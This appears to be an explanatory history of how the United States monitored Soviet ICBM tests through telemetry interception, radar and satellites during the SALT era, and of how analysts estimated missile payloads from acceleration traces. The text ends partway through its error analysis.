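# How the United States and the Soviet Union judged each other's missiles and bombers, and the SALT II dispute over encrypted telemetry

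## The weapons, the measurements and the treaties

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union aimed thousands of nuclear warheads at each other, and for most of that time neither government let the other's inspectors near its missiles or bombers. Each had to judge the other's weapons from a distance. American analysts relied heavily on test flights to assess Soviet missiles. A missile under test radios measurements of its own behaviour to engineers on the ground, and American listening posts picked up these signals. During the 1970s Soviet engineers began to encrypt some of these measurements. The two governments disputed how much encryption to allow under SALT II, the strategic arms treaty of 1979, and for years after the signing the United States continued to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty's rule on encryption.

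### A missile flight from launch to impact

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. The *SALT II Text* (1979) uses that figure because it is the shortest distance between the north-eastern edge of the continental United States and the north-western edge of the continental Soviet Union. The engines burn for only the first few minutes. The payload then coasts under gravity, so its speed and direction when the engines stop largely determine where it lands.

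*Booster Characteristics* (1984), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, describes the flight of an imaginary Soviet ICBM with the engine timings of the American MX missile. Steam pushes the missile out of its canister and the first stage ignites. It burns for about 55 seconds and burns out at an altitude of 22 kilometres. The second stage burns for another 55 seconds, up to 82 kilometres, and the third for 60 seconds, up to about 200 kilometres. The boost phase ends there, after roughly three minutes. Its last few seconds are crucial, because a missile that loses thrust even slightly early drops its warheads far short of the target.

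A small manoeuvring stage remains, called the post-boost vehicle or "bus". It carries the re-entry vehicles, each of which takes one warhead back down through the atmosphere. For the next 500 seconds or so the bus fires its thrusters to adjust its path slightly, releases a re-entry vehicle, adjusts again and releases the next, so that each one heads for a different place. It can also drop decoys. The bus finishes about 650 seconds into the flight, when the missile is close to its highest point, 1,200 kilometres up.

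Everything then falls, and at about 100 kilometres the air starts to heat the objects and slow the lighter ones. Below 50 kilometres the deceleration becomes violent and the empty bus breaks up, while the re-entry vehicles continue at about 23 degrees to the horizontal. *Booster Characteristics* gives somewhat over two minutes for the fall from 100 kilometres to the ground. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives less than one minute, after three to five minutes of boost and 20 to 30 of coasting. The shorter figure fits the geometry better, since a warhead arriving at 7 kilometres a second on that slope loses nearly 3 kilometres of height every second.

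Most Soviet ICBMs of the period used liquid fuel and burned for longer. The SS-18 (Soviet name R-36M), the largest ICBM in the world, burned for five minutes and shut down at 300 to 400 kilometres. Soviet crews launched their test missiles from two ranges, Tyuratam in Kazakhstan and Plesetsk in northern Russia, and aimed them at the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific coast. A test flight therefore went through the same phases as a wartime flight, though it coasted for less time, and stayed almost entirely over Soviet territory.

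### Why a missile broadcasts its own performance

Engineers cannot take a missile apart after a test flight, because the stages crash along the route and the re-entry vehicle hits the ground at several thousand kilometres an hour. To learn whether a pump lost pressure or a stage shut down late, they fit the missile with sensors that measure acceleration, pressure, fuel level and many other quantities. The missile radios these readings, called telemetry, to the ground as it flies. Radio has a large advantage over an onboard recorder because engineers already have the data up to the moment of failure if the missile explodes.

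But anyone with a good enough antenna and a clear line to the missile can receive the signal too, and the signal reaches farther as the missile climbs. If $R$ is the radius of the Earth and $h$ the height of the missile, the farthest point on the ground with a clear line to it is $R \arccos\frac{R}{R+h}$ away. This distance is about 530 kilometres at first-stage burnout, 22 kilometres up, about 1,600 kilometres at a height of 200 kilometres, and about 3,600 kilometres at the top of the trajectory. A listener well outside the Soviet border would miss the first minute of the signal but could receive much of the rest.

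Intercepted telemetry is hard to interpret because most of it carries many measurements at once, and the eavesdropper has no list of which is which. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), lists what American analysts hoped to learn about a missile: what kind of engines it had, how much weight it could lift, how far it could go, how its guidance worked, how accurate it was, and what was going wrong in its development. No single kind of sensor could answer all these questions, so analysts combined telemetry with radar, infrared and optical data.

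Telemetry encryption means sending the readings in code. Anyone with an antenna in range can still receive the signal, but only the tester can decode it.

### How many warheads, how close, against how strong a target

By the late 1970s, American planners worried most about an attack on their missiles in their silos, the underground concrete shafts that housed them. In the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), Robert Soule explained that such an attack would require accurate missiles that each carried several powerful warheads. Most of the terms used in the dispute relate to these requirements.

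Throw-weight is the useful load that a missile can deliver once its main engines have stopped, and it limits how many warheads of a given size the missile could carry. SALT II's negotiators defined it as the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that releases and aims them, and the decoys and other aids for getting past defences. They counted a release mechanism towards throw-weight only if it could add no more than 1,000 metres per second to the speed of the re-entry vehicles, because anything stronger is in effect another rocket stage.

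A missile can use its throw-weight for one large warhead or several smaller ones. Some early designs scattered a few warheads around a single target. With multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), the bus can send each warhead to a different target. Under SALT II, a missile type counted as MIRVed once its owner had flight-tested it with two or more such vehicles, even if other tests had used a single warhead. Every launcher for that type then counted against the MIRV ceiling. A single test could therefore change how hundreds of silos counted under the treaty, which gave each side a strong reason to watch the other's tests closely.

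Three Soviet MIRVed ICBMs come up repeatedly in the argument. The warhead loads in this table are the Congressional Budget Office's from 1978, and the launcher numbers are the Pentagon's from the early 1980s, as reproduced in *Booster Characteristics*.

| Western name | Soviet name | Name in SALT II | Warheads per missile | Launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-17 | MR UR-100 | RS-16 | 4 | 150 |
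| SS-18 | R-36M | RS-20 | 8 to 10 | 308 |
| SS-19 | UR-100N | RS-18 | 6 | 330 |

If every launcher held a fully loaded missile, that makes somewhere between 5,000 and 5,700 warheads, against about a thousand American Minuteman silos.

Circular error probable (CEP) measures a missile's accuracy. It is the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads would fall. If the misses follow a bell curve, spread equally in all directions around the aim point, the share landing within a distance $r$ is $1 - 2^{-(r/\mathrm{CEP})^2}$, so about 94 per cent land within two CEPs.

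The last term is silo hardness, the target's ability to withstand a nuclear explosion's wave of air pressure. Engineers rate a silo by the overpressure (pressure above normal atmospheric pressure) it can survive, in pounds per square inch (psi). A few psi will wreck an ordinary house. Soule assumed 2,000 psi for Minuteman silos, but the uncertainty was wide, so Soule varied the figure from 1,000 to 2,500 to estimate the range of possible outcomes.

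A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes close enough for the overpressure at the silo to exceed its hardness. That distance grows only with the cube root of the warhead's yield, its explosive energy. Doubling the distance takes eight times the yield, but halving the CEP gives much the same benefit. The fiercest arguments were therefore over accuracy, where a difference of a few hundred feet in an estimate could decide whether the American silos looked safe.

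### Who made the American estimates

Several agencies worked on Soviet missiles at once. Until 1959 each military service intercepted telemetry for itself. That year the Pentagon put the work under the NSA, and in 1964 it set up a joint centre of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to alert ships, aircraft and ground stations when a Soviet launch was coming. The NSA processed the recordings and sent its reports to the rest of the intelligence community, including the Army, Navy and Air Force intelligence centres. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had its own analysts on the subject. The agencies sometimes reached different answers from the same evidence.

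The government used the National Intelligence Estimate to reach a single answer. *Intentions and Capabilities* (Steury 1996), a CIA collection of declassified estimates on Soviet strategic forces, describes how the estimates were produced. The National Security Council named the subjects it wanted covered, and the heads of the intelligence agencies, sitting as the US Intelligence Board, agreed on a yearly programme. A Board of National Estimates, made up of 10 to 15 senior people, many of them academics, collected contributions from the agencies and wrote the draft, which the Intelligence Board then reviewed. In 1973 a system of National Intelligence Officers replaced the drafting board's parent office.

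The Director of Central Intelligence issued the finished estimate under his own authority and was solely responsible for its judgments. Some directors used that authority more than others. Admiral Stansfield Turner, for example, personally wrote the key judgments of the 1979 and 1980 estimates on Soviet strategic forces.

According to Steury, the word "estimate" meant that the judgment was partly speculative, and the word "national" meant that the agencies agreed or had at least registered "informed dissent". Air Force intelligence, the Navy and the Marine Corps each took part in their own right (all three are listed as participants in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, an estimate from the mid-1980s), and a service that disagreed with the majority could record its own view. Some officials complained that coordination produced "lowest common denominator" assessments and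 preferred the sharper papers of individual agencies.

### The treaties, 1972 to 1991

American and Soviet negotiators opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in Helsinki in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed two agreements, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles and stayed in force until 2002. The Interim Agreement temporarily limited offensive missiles. In both, the two sides promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", but exempted existing construction practices. Neither text mentioned telemetry. The ABM Treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met twice a year to discuss compliance.

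Work on a longer-lasting agreement began that November. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on an outline that limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Negotiating the details took more than four years, which the Federation of American Scientists attributes largely to disagreement over cruise missiles and the Soviet bomber that the West called Backfire.

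President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty set overall ceilings and allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, a category the two sides later disputed. It repeated the 1972 rule on concealment and added an understanding on telemetry encryption. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay considering the treaty, and neither country ever ratified it. Each government said it would observe the treaty anyway, as long as the other did.

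On 26 May 1986, President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) lists three Soviet violations that Reagan cited: a second new type of ICBM (the SS-25 Topol), too many launchers and bombers, and encrypted telemetry. In the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed on 31 July 1991, the two governments agreed to give each other tapes of the telemetry from their missile tests.

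### Checking without inspectors

Throughout the SALT years, each side had to use "national technical means", its own equipment for watching from outside, to check the other's compliance. *Acronyms and Glossary*, an appendix to the Office of Technology Assessment's study of where to base the MX, lists among them photographic satellites, radars and optical instruments on aircraft, ships' radars, ground stations, seismic recorders and antennas for collecting telemetry. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains that satellites did most of the monitoring and that neither government spoke publicly about its own, so the vague phrase was useful. In 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, proposed building a separate, openly acknowledged satellite just for checking treaties, so that the secret ones could stay secret, but the administration did not take up the idea.

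Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, traced the phrase to the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s and credited the Soviet side with the word "technical". Perry, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, also described how the United States came to do without inspectors. From 1946 American negotiators had insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and the Soviets usually replied that inspection before complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. By 1965 some American officials thought they could count missile launchers well enough without it. Paul Warnke, then an assistant secretary of defense, suggested this in public in October 1967, and from July 1968 the government was privately ready to do without on-site inspection. Official policy still called for it until 1970, when Moscow rejected inspection outright.

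Moscow had reasons besides secrecy to refuse on-site inspection. Perry quotes the journalist John Newhouse's observation that Soviet inspectors would have gained little from access to American sites, since the United States concealed so little. The United States could give up its demand for inspection because it was confident in its satellites. By 1968 US analysts were willing to say flatly that the Soviet Union had started no new ICBM complexes in the past year. It was less clear what Moscow had accepted. Its negotiators distinguished permissible national means from espionage and gave American U-2 spy plane flights as an example of espionage, but nobody wrote the distinction into a treaty, and the American delegation chose not to press the point.

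Satellite photographs showed how many silos there were but much less about the missiles inside, and this limitation already shaped the 1972 agreements. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, Washington had wanted to limit the testing and deployment of MIRVs, which it thought it could monitor. Moscow offered to limit production and deployment instead but refused the inspections needed to check production, and SALT I did not limit MIRVs. Throw-weight raised a similar problem. In October 1969 the American group planning for verification listed control of throw-weight as a requirement, but Captain John Meceda, who reported on its meetings to the agency that ran the satellites, noted that the group gave no indication of how anyone could verify it.

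## How the United States collected signals from Soviet missile tests

American analysts studied test flights to learn what satellite photographs could not show. A missile fired from Tyuratam at the impact area on Kamchatka covered about 6,300 kilometres in less than half an hour, and no American ground station had a line of sight to the whole route. A crew on a mountain in Iran might record the upper stages firing, while another on an island off Alaska, about 8,000 kilometres away, waited for the re-entry vehicle to come down.

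### Warning before a launch

The crews needed to know when to start listening. According to Bernard (2004), in *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story*, a history for the NSA, the usual recorder of the late 1950s ran for only fifteen minutes on a reel. An operator who started too early could run out of tape before the missile arrived. Aircraft also had to be in the air by then.

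Much of the advance warning of launches came from Soviet communications that American listeners monitored. When these showed that a launch was near, the Air Force sent up aircraft such as the EB-47, a bomber converted to record telemetry. Satellites that intercepted communications probably gave similar warnings later, according to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*. Field stations reported any activity at Tyuratam with "emergency" precedence.

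At first nobody coordinated the collectors. In the article *The Defense Special Missile and Astronautics Center*, written in 1981, Bernard recalled that Pentagon officials often received more reports about a launch than there were stations collecting on it. Each report covered only part of the event, and some contradicted others. In 1964 the Pentagon created a joint centre, the Defense Special Missile and Astronautics Center (DEFSMAC), to fix this.

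Richelson (2014) published the directive of 27 April 1964 that founded DEFSMAC in *Intelligence Center Tracks Missile Launches Worldwide 24/7*. The directive required DEFSMAC to watch foreign missile and space activity around the clock, direct the Pentagon's collectors, send them technical support including tip-offs, and report on each launch using the data that arrived within 72 hours. The centre opened at NSA headquarters on 1 June. Its watch officers had direct teletype lines to many of the collectors, so they could alert a ship or an aircraft and receive the first results over the same circuit.

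DEFSMAC owned none of the ships, aircraft or stations it alerted. Their parent organisations had ordered them to follow its guidance when time was short, but it could not send up an aircraft without approval from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The CIA had opened its own missile analysis centre in 1963, and CIA director John McCone rejected a proposal for a joint Pentagon-CIA coordinating group. In 1973 the agency merged its centre into a new Office of Weapons Intelligence.

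The number of Soviet missile launches DEFSMAC recorded rose from 174 in 1964 to 1,045 in 1978. Within those totals, launches of ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles rose from 48 to 108, or from about one a week to two.

Even the number of tests was useful evidence. American stations intercepted telemetry from four Soviet ICBMs in 1958 and fifteen in 1959, when American officials were arguing over whether the Soviet Union already had hundreds of ICBMs in service. Analysts concluded from the telemetry that the Soviet programme was still in development and moving at a measured pace. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only four of these missiles, as The Space Review recounts.

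### Why a listening post had to be close

Soviet missiles sent their telemetry at very high radio frequencies and above, and such signals travel in nearly straight lines. Ignoring the height of the station and the bending of radio waves in the air, a listener at distance $d$ can receive the signal only once the missile is above a height of about

$$h \approx \frac{d^2}{2R}$$

where $R$ is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 kilometres. The hidden height grows with the square of the distance, so a station twice as far away misses four times as much of the climb. The table applies this to the main posts, with distances measured on the map.

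| Listening post | Distance from Tyuratam | Lowest height in view |
|---|---|---|
| Kabkan, north-eastern Iran | 1,030 km | 83 km |
| Behshahr, northern Iran | 1,310 km | 135 km |
| Peshawar, Pakistan | 1,500 km | 177 km |
| Sites in Turkey | 2,000 to 2,300 km | 314 to 415 km |

The third stage of the hypothetical missile in *Booster Characteristics* burns from an altitude of 82 kilometres to about 200. A station at Kabkan would receive signals from the start of that burn, one at Behshahr would receive them for roughly the second half of the stage's climb, and one in Turkey would receive none during the boost phase. The SS-18's engines burned up to 300 or 400 kilometres, so stations in Turkey could perhaps have received signals from the last part of its burn.

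First-stage data was harder to get. Kabkan had a better view than the table suggests because it stood at 6,500 feet (nearly 2,000 metres), where the horizon is about 160 kilometres away. This lowers the minimum visible height to about 60 kilometres, or to between 40 and 50 once the bending of radio waves in the lower atmosphere is included. Liquid-fuelled Soviet missiles shed their first stages higher up than the imaginary missile, so Kabkan could plausibly have recorded the end of a first-stage burn. No other post in the table had much chance of this.

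A high-flying aircraft could pick up signals from earlier in a missile's flight than a ground post could. In 1959 a U-2 spy plane flying along the Soviet-Iranian border recorded telemetry from the first stage of a Soviet ICBM. From 20 kilometres up, the horizon is about 500 kilometres away, and Tyuratam was roughly another 500 kilometres beyond it. The plane would therefore have had a clear line of sight once the missile had climbed to about 20 kilometres. The EB-47s flew lower, and their crews did not get first-stage data from Tyuratam. Unlike a ground post, though, a U-2 could not watch for launches every day of the year.

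### The posts in Turkey and Iran

The first posts were in Turkey because the first target was Kapustin Yar, a test range near the Volga where Soviet crews launched shorter-range missiles. The range is about 1,100 kilometres from Sinop, on Turkey's Black Sea coast. In late 1954 the head of the CIA's electronic intelligence branch argued that existing sites in Turkey could probably receive missile telemetry from there, and he followed this up with calculations in January 1955. American operators made the first successful recording on 20 June 1956, from a short-range SS-1. The signal had 16 channels, and a second type, intercepted a month later, had 48. Both were easier to recognise because Soviet engineers had based them on German wartime equipment, but the engineers soon moved on to their own designs.

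Operators often did not know in advance which frequency a missile would use. Bernard credits much of the early success to a motor-driven receiver that continuously swept a band of frequencies, and to a new type of antenna that worked over a wide band without losing sensitivity.

When Soviet crews began flying ICBMs from Tyuratam, the Turkish sites were about twice as far from the launches as before, and Iran was closer. In 1956 the CIA had judged that it could intercept communications, and perhaps telemetry, from northern Iran, and it set up a post it expected to be temporary at one of the Shah's hunting palaces outside Behshahr. By 1959 the post was collecting telemetry from Tyuratam. In 1964 the agency opened a second post near Kabkan, which The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop* describes as much closer to the launch site than any other American station. The two posts became known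 as Tacksman I and Tacksman II.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases* (2024) reprints a March 1979 *New York Times* interview with Philip McCabe, who had worked at both bases. About 15 to 18 Americans ran Kabkan at a time, alongside Iranian clerks, technicians and guards. A plane brought food twice a week and took the recordings away. After an important test, a crew member carried the tapes to the United States so that they arrived within 29 hours.

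The Soviets knew about Kabkan. McCabe said that Soviet pilots, who had Iranian permission to cross the country, sometimes flew a few hundred feet above the base and photographed it. Soviet specialists could infer from the size and shape of the antennas which frequencies the Americans were monitoring, because an antenna's dimensions largely determine the frequencies it receives well. McCabe believed the Soviets then tried to mislead the Americans. The flights and the attempted deception are one man's account, given in a newspaper interview.

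### What radar added

Telemetry gave analysts readings from inside the missile, but only those its designers chose to send. Radar measured the missile's position and speed whether or not the missile was transmitting, and it could also track objects that sent no signals, such as spent stages and decoys.

Tracking a missile by radar takes far more power than listening to its telemetry. A telemetry signal spreads out once, on its way from the missile to the listener, so doubling the distance cuts its strength to a quarter. A radar pulse spreads out on the way to the missile, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so doubling the distance cuts the echo's strength to a sixteenth.

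The United States built such a radar at Diyarbakir in eastern Turkey to watch launches from Kapustin Yar. General Electric won the contract in October 1954 and had nine months to finish. *The Diyarbkir Radar*, an article by Zabetakis and Peterson in the CIA's in-house journal, records that the company missed its deadline of 1 June 1955 by fifteen minutes. Two weeks later the crew detected their first Soviet missile, and by March 1964 they had reported 508 sightings.

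After an upgrade in 1958, the radar had two antennas, the larger 300 feet long and 150 feet high. They sent out sixteen fixed beams, each with a peak power of about 1.2 million watts. The radar therefore could not follow a missile across the sky, and the crew recorded it as it crossed one beam after another.

Each pulse lasted 2,000 microseconds, which gave it enough energy to return a detectable echo from far away. But a plain pulse of that length would blur the measured distance by about 300 kilometres. The engineers therefore marked each pulse with a code, which the receiver used to compress the echo a hundredfold, to 20 microseconds. This made the distances accurate to within 5 nautical miles, or about 9 kilometres. The receiver also measured how much the missile's motion shifted the echo's frequency, which gave the missile's speed towards or away from the radar. A single reading placed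 that speed only within a band about 400 metres per second wide.

Analysts at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio combined these readings into a trajectory. They fitted smooth curves to the distance, bearing and elevation over time, threw out any distance reading that lay too far from its curve, and used the curves to estimate the missile's position and velocity at one moment. Once the engines have stopped, gravity does almost all the rest. If the missile is at distance $r$ from the centre of the Earth and moving at speed $v$, it follows an ellipse whose half-length $a$ satisfies

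$$\frac{1}{a} = \frac{2}{r} - \frac{v^2}{GM}$$

where $GM$ is the Earth's mass multiplied by the gravitational constant. The direction of motion then gives the ellipse's shape. The computer adjusted the ellipse until it matched the whole set of observations as closely as possible. If it cut the Earth's surface, the object was a missile and the intersection marked roughly where it would land. If it did not, the object was a satellite. For ICBMs, Zabetakis and Peterson put the error in range from ignoring engine thrust and air resistance at about 50 nautical miles, or 93 kilometres. That was good enough to tell a test to Kamchatka from one into the Pacific, but far too coarse for estimating accuracy.

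In 1964 the Air Force added a second radar at Diyarbakir that could track a target, which helped analysts estimate the target's size and shape. It had installed a radar of the original Diyarbakir model on the Alaskan island of Shemya in the late 1950s, and it later added more precise tracking radars there. The Shemya radars mattered more for ICBMs because they covered the end of the flight.

Engineers at Behshahr also picked up beams from Soviet missile-tracking radars after they reflected off the missiles. The radars were well below the horizon from Iran, so the Americans could not receive the beams directly, but an antenna pointed at a missile could pick up the part of the beam that bounced off it. In an article reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, Eugene Poteat, the CIA engineer who proposed the project, wrote that over the years it recorded nearly all the Soviet ground-based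 missile-tracking radars. Some of them were at a test range almost a thousand miles away.

### The middle of the flight

At the highest point of its flight, about 1,100 kilometres up, the missile was over Siberia and more than 4,000 kilometres from both Kabkan and Shemya, too far for either post to receive its signals. The gap in coverage lasted several minutes, and a satellite was the obvious way to fill it.

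The first American satellite built to collect telemetry, Pundit I, went up in October 1963. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran American spy satellites, flew it for the NSA. The NRO's published satellite launches at the time measured radiation around the Earth and provided a cover story for secret missions like this one. Three more Pundits followed by April 1965, though one failed to reach orbit. The Pundits collected little telemetry because a satellite in low orbit passes over any one place quickly, and because the missile signals were hard to pick out from the many others over the Soviet Union. Satellites launched in 1967 and 1969 with improved filters reportedly did better.

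The CIA solved the problem of time by placing a satellite called Rhyolite in a very high orbit. A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same region. From that height it has a clear line of sight to everything within about 9,000 kilometres of the point beneath it, enough to cover the whole route from Tyuratam to Kamchatka. Rhyolite could also pick up signals from missiles still on the launch pad, which no ground post could do. But the signal reaching it was more than a thousand times weaker than at Kabkan, so it needed a much larger antenna for the same quality. The government deleted most of the passages on satellite collection before releasing Bernard's history, and outsiders still cannot tell how complete the satellite recordings were.

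### Shemya, the ships and Cobra Ball

The Soviet impact area on Kamchatka was easier to reach. Bernard (2012), in *In the Forefront of Foreign Missile and Space Intelligence*, called its location fortunate, since many other Soviet test ranges lay deep inside the country. The United States could collect signals from Shemya, an island at the western end of the Aleutian chain, and from ships and aircraft in the open ocean.

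An Army sergeant named Clampett set up the first station on Shemya, a makeshift one in an unused building that the staff called Fort Clampett. On 30 January 1958, Army operators on the island made the first successful recording of telemetry from a re-entering Soviet ICBM. In 1967 the NSA opened a much larger station, Anders, whose four horn-shaped antennas could follow a missile automatically.

Even Shemya was too far away to see the last part of the flight. It is about 930 kilometres from the impact area, so by the same formula its crews lost the re-entry vehicle at a height of about 70 kilometres. Collectors had to get closer to record the violent deceleration below 50 kilometres.

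From 1961 the Navy flew modified EA-3B aircraft from Shemya, with Army specialists on board to operate the telemetry equipment. By 1968 the Air Force had converted three larger EC-135 jets, known as Cobra Ball, which carried cameras, other optical instruments, and receivers for telemetry and communications. An aircraft 10 kilometres up has a horizon about 360 kilometres away, so if it circled within that distance of the impact area, it could keep a re-entry vehicle in view all the way to the ground. It could also film several re-entry vehicles coming down at once, including any that were not transmitting. In the Pacific, other crews searched for radio commands that Soviet ships might be sending to missiles in flight. Analysts in the late 1950s were unsure whether Soviet ICBMs steered themselves or relied on guidance from the ground, and intercepting such commands would have helped them find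 out.

The Navy and the Air Force also used ships. Two large vessels built to track American missile tests, the *General H. H. Arnold* and the *General Hoyt S. Vandenberg*, sailed to the Pacific several times a year when the United States expected Soviet tests. Both had radar and telemetry receivers. Small destroyer escorts monitored tests in which the Soviets fired missiles past Kamchatka into the open ocean.

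A former crew member of one of these escorts, the *McMorris*, described the routine for the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association. The alert usually came 15 to 20 minutes before the missile arrived, which suggests that the missile was already in the air. The captain worked out the likely impact area from the positions of the Soviet tracking ships. If no other American escort was there, the *McMorris* generally sailed into the middle of the area for the best chance of recovering pieces of the warhead. The crew started their recorders only when they thought the missile was about ten minutes away, so that the tape would not run out during re-entry.

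### Sites lost before 1979

The weak point of this network was its dependence on other governments. The United States could monitor the Kamchatka end mostly from its own territory, aircraft and ships, but it relied on Pakistan, Turkey and Iran to monitor the Tyuratam end.

The United States lost its sites in Pakistan first. Some American collection flights from there stopped in 1965, when war broke out between Pakistan and India. The lease on the Peshawar station ran out in 1968 without being renewed, and the Americans had left by 1970. The Space Review reports that the Iranian posts and a new system called Rainfall, probably a satellite, took over much of Peshawar's work.

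After Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey in 1975, American operations there stopped for three years. The United States lost the use of its oldest telemetry sites and of the Diyarbakir radar, which monitored missile tests at Kapustin Yar. The loss was smaller for monitoring ICBM tests, because the Turkish sites could not receive signals from a missile launched at Tyuratam until most or all of its boost phase was over.

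Civil war in Ethiopia forced the NSA to close Stonehouse, a station at Asmara with dishes 85 and 150 feet across. The closure hardly affected coverage of missile tests, though histories often count it among the major losses of the decade. Stonehouse existed mainly to receive faint signals from Soviet probes near the Moon, Mars and Venus, and the NSA turned to its British counterpart, GCHQ, for those.

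By 1978 the United States could monitor re-entries over Kamchatka from Shemya, ships and Cobra Ball aircraft, and could cope with losing any one of them. To monitor launches, it had satellites and, as far as the released histories show, only two ground posts close enough to Tyuratam to record the early part of a flight. Both posts were in Iran, and the CIA lost them in early 1979.

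## How analysts turned telemetry into a missile's weight and payload

The tapes from Iran and Shemya contained the Soviet engineers' readings but no labels. An American official quoted in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979), an article in the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, said an ICBM test had about 50 channels. Instrument specialists at the Soviet range had a key to the channels and a list of calibrations, the conversion factors that turn the height of a line on a chart into units of pressure or temperature. The American analysts had neither, and the recordings were often poor. An NSA engineer quoted in The Space Review called the raw data "noisy, degraded, incomplete, and imperfectly instrumented".

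According to Bernard, before analysts could read any measurements they had to confirm that a signal was telemetry, link it to a particular test, work out what the test was for, and discover how the Soviet equipment coded its readings. David Brandwein explained the next steps in *Telemetry Analysis*, a secret 1964 article for the CIA's in-house journal.

### Telling the traces apart

Each channel appeared on a strip of paper as a line that rose and fell with time. Brandwein started from the fact that rocket engineers everywhere need certain readings. They always measure the missile's acceleration and the pressure in the combustion chamber. With liquid-fuel engines, they probably also measure the pressure before and after each pump, the flow of fuel and oxidizer, and the speed of the turbine that drives the pumps. Analysts therefore looked in the Soviet recordings for counterparts of the readings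 from American flights, and checked each guess against the laws of physics.

Acceleration has a distinctive shape. If an engine pushes with a steady thrust, the missile speeds up more and more quickly because it is burning off its own weight. Suppose it weighs $W_0$ at ignition, burns a weight $w$ of propellant every second, and has a thrust $F$. Then $t$ seconds after ignition its acceleration, in multiples of normal gravity, is

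$$a = \frac{F}{W_0 - wt}$$

which Brandwein wrote as

$$a\,(K_1 - t) = K_2, \qquad K_1 = \frac{W_0}{w}, \quad K_2 = \frac{F}{w}$$

The curve is a hyperbola that rises to infinity at $K_1$, the time at which the missile would have burned away its entire weight. $K_2$ is the specific impulse, the thrust an engine gets from each pound of propellant it burns per second. It depends mainly on the propellant.

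Analysts can test whether a trace shows acceleration by plotting one divided by its height against time. An acceleration trace gives a straight line that reaches zero at $K_1$. They do not need to know the trace's scale, because changing the scale leaves the line straight and it still reaches zero at the same time. They only need to know the trace's zero level, which they can read when the engines are off and the missile is coasting above the atmosphere.

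Analysts next look for the chamber pressure. Thrust is proportional to it, so small wobbles in the pressure also appear in the acceleration. A trace that has the same wobbles as the acceleration but does not climb is probably the chamber pressure.

The other engine readings are easiest to tell apart when the engine shuts down. Pressures in the engine's feed pipes fall to zero in much less than a second, while the heavy turbine takes four to eight seconds to stop. Brandwein therefore thought it vital that a recording include a shutdown or a similar transition. A short recording that included a shutdown could be more useful than a long one of steady burning.

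By comparing the flight with earlier ones, analysts could already tell whether the missile was new, whether it burned solid or liquid fuel, and how many stages it had.

### Weighing a missile by its acceleration

Brandwein's worked example is an imaginary two-stage missile whose acceleration trace covers the whole powered flight.

| Seconds after launch | Acceleration trace | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
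| 0 to 100 | Rises along a curve | The first stage burns |
| 100 to 105 | Zero | The missile coasts |
| 105 to 250 | Rises along a second curve | The second stage burns |
| 250 to 260 | Low plateau | Small vernier engines adjust the final speed |
| 270 | Short dip below zero | Retrorockets push the empty stage away from the payload |
| 308 | No signal | The second curve, if extended, reaches infinity |

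Comparing the height of the plateau with the height just before the main engine stopped gives the vernier engines' share of the thrust. The most valuable number in the table is 308, the time in seconds at which the missile would have weighed nothing if the second stage had kept burning at the same rate. The stage burned for 145 seconds and stopped 58 seconds before that time. The weight burned is proportional to the burn time, so the weight left at burnout was 58/145, or 0.40, of the weight of propellant the stage had burned.

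The figure of 308 comes entirely from the proportions of the trace. Ignition came 203 seconds before the point at which acceleration would become infinite, and burnout came 58 seconds before it, so the trace must be 3.5 times as high at burnout as at ignition. An analyst who measures that ratio can work back to 308 without knowing what acceleration either height represents.

If the second stage burned 100 tonnes of propellant, for example, the missile weighed 40 tonnes at burnout, and the payload cannot have weighed more than that. If the empty stage weighed 10 tonnes, the payload weighed 30. (These are round numbers for easy arithmetic; no ICBM carried close to 30 tonnes.) The analyst then repeats the procedure for the first stage, treating the loaded second stage and everything on top of it, 140 tonnes in all, as the payload. This gives the weight of the whole missile at every moment from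 lift-off to burnout.

The method is sensitive to small errors. The next table shows how the result changes if the analyst puts the end of the curve five seconds too early or too late.

| Curve reaches infinity at | Weight left ÷ propellant burned | Weight at burnout | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303 s | 0.366 | 36.6 t | 26.6 t |
| 308 s | 0.400 | 40.0 t | 30.0 t |
| 313 s | 0.434 | 43.4 t | 33.4 t |

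An error of five seconds in 308, less than 2 per cent, changes the payload estimate by more than 11 per cent. That is over twice the 5 per cent change in throw-weight that SALT II later treated as one sign of a new type of missile. To get the payload within 5 per cent, the analyst would have to place the end of the curve within about two seconds, which means measuring the 3.5 ratio to better than 3 per cent on a noisy trace.

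Subtracting the empty stage's weight to get the payload makes the percentage error larger. If the empty stage weighed 20 tonnes instead of 10, the payload would be 20 tonnes, and the same five-second error would change the payload estimate by 17 per cent.

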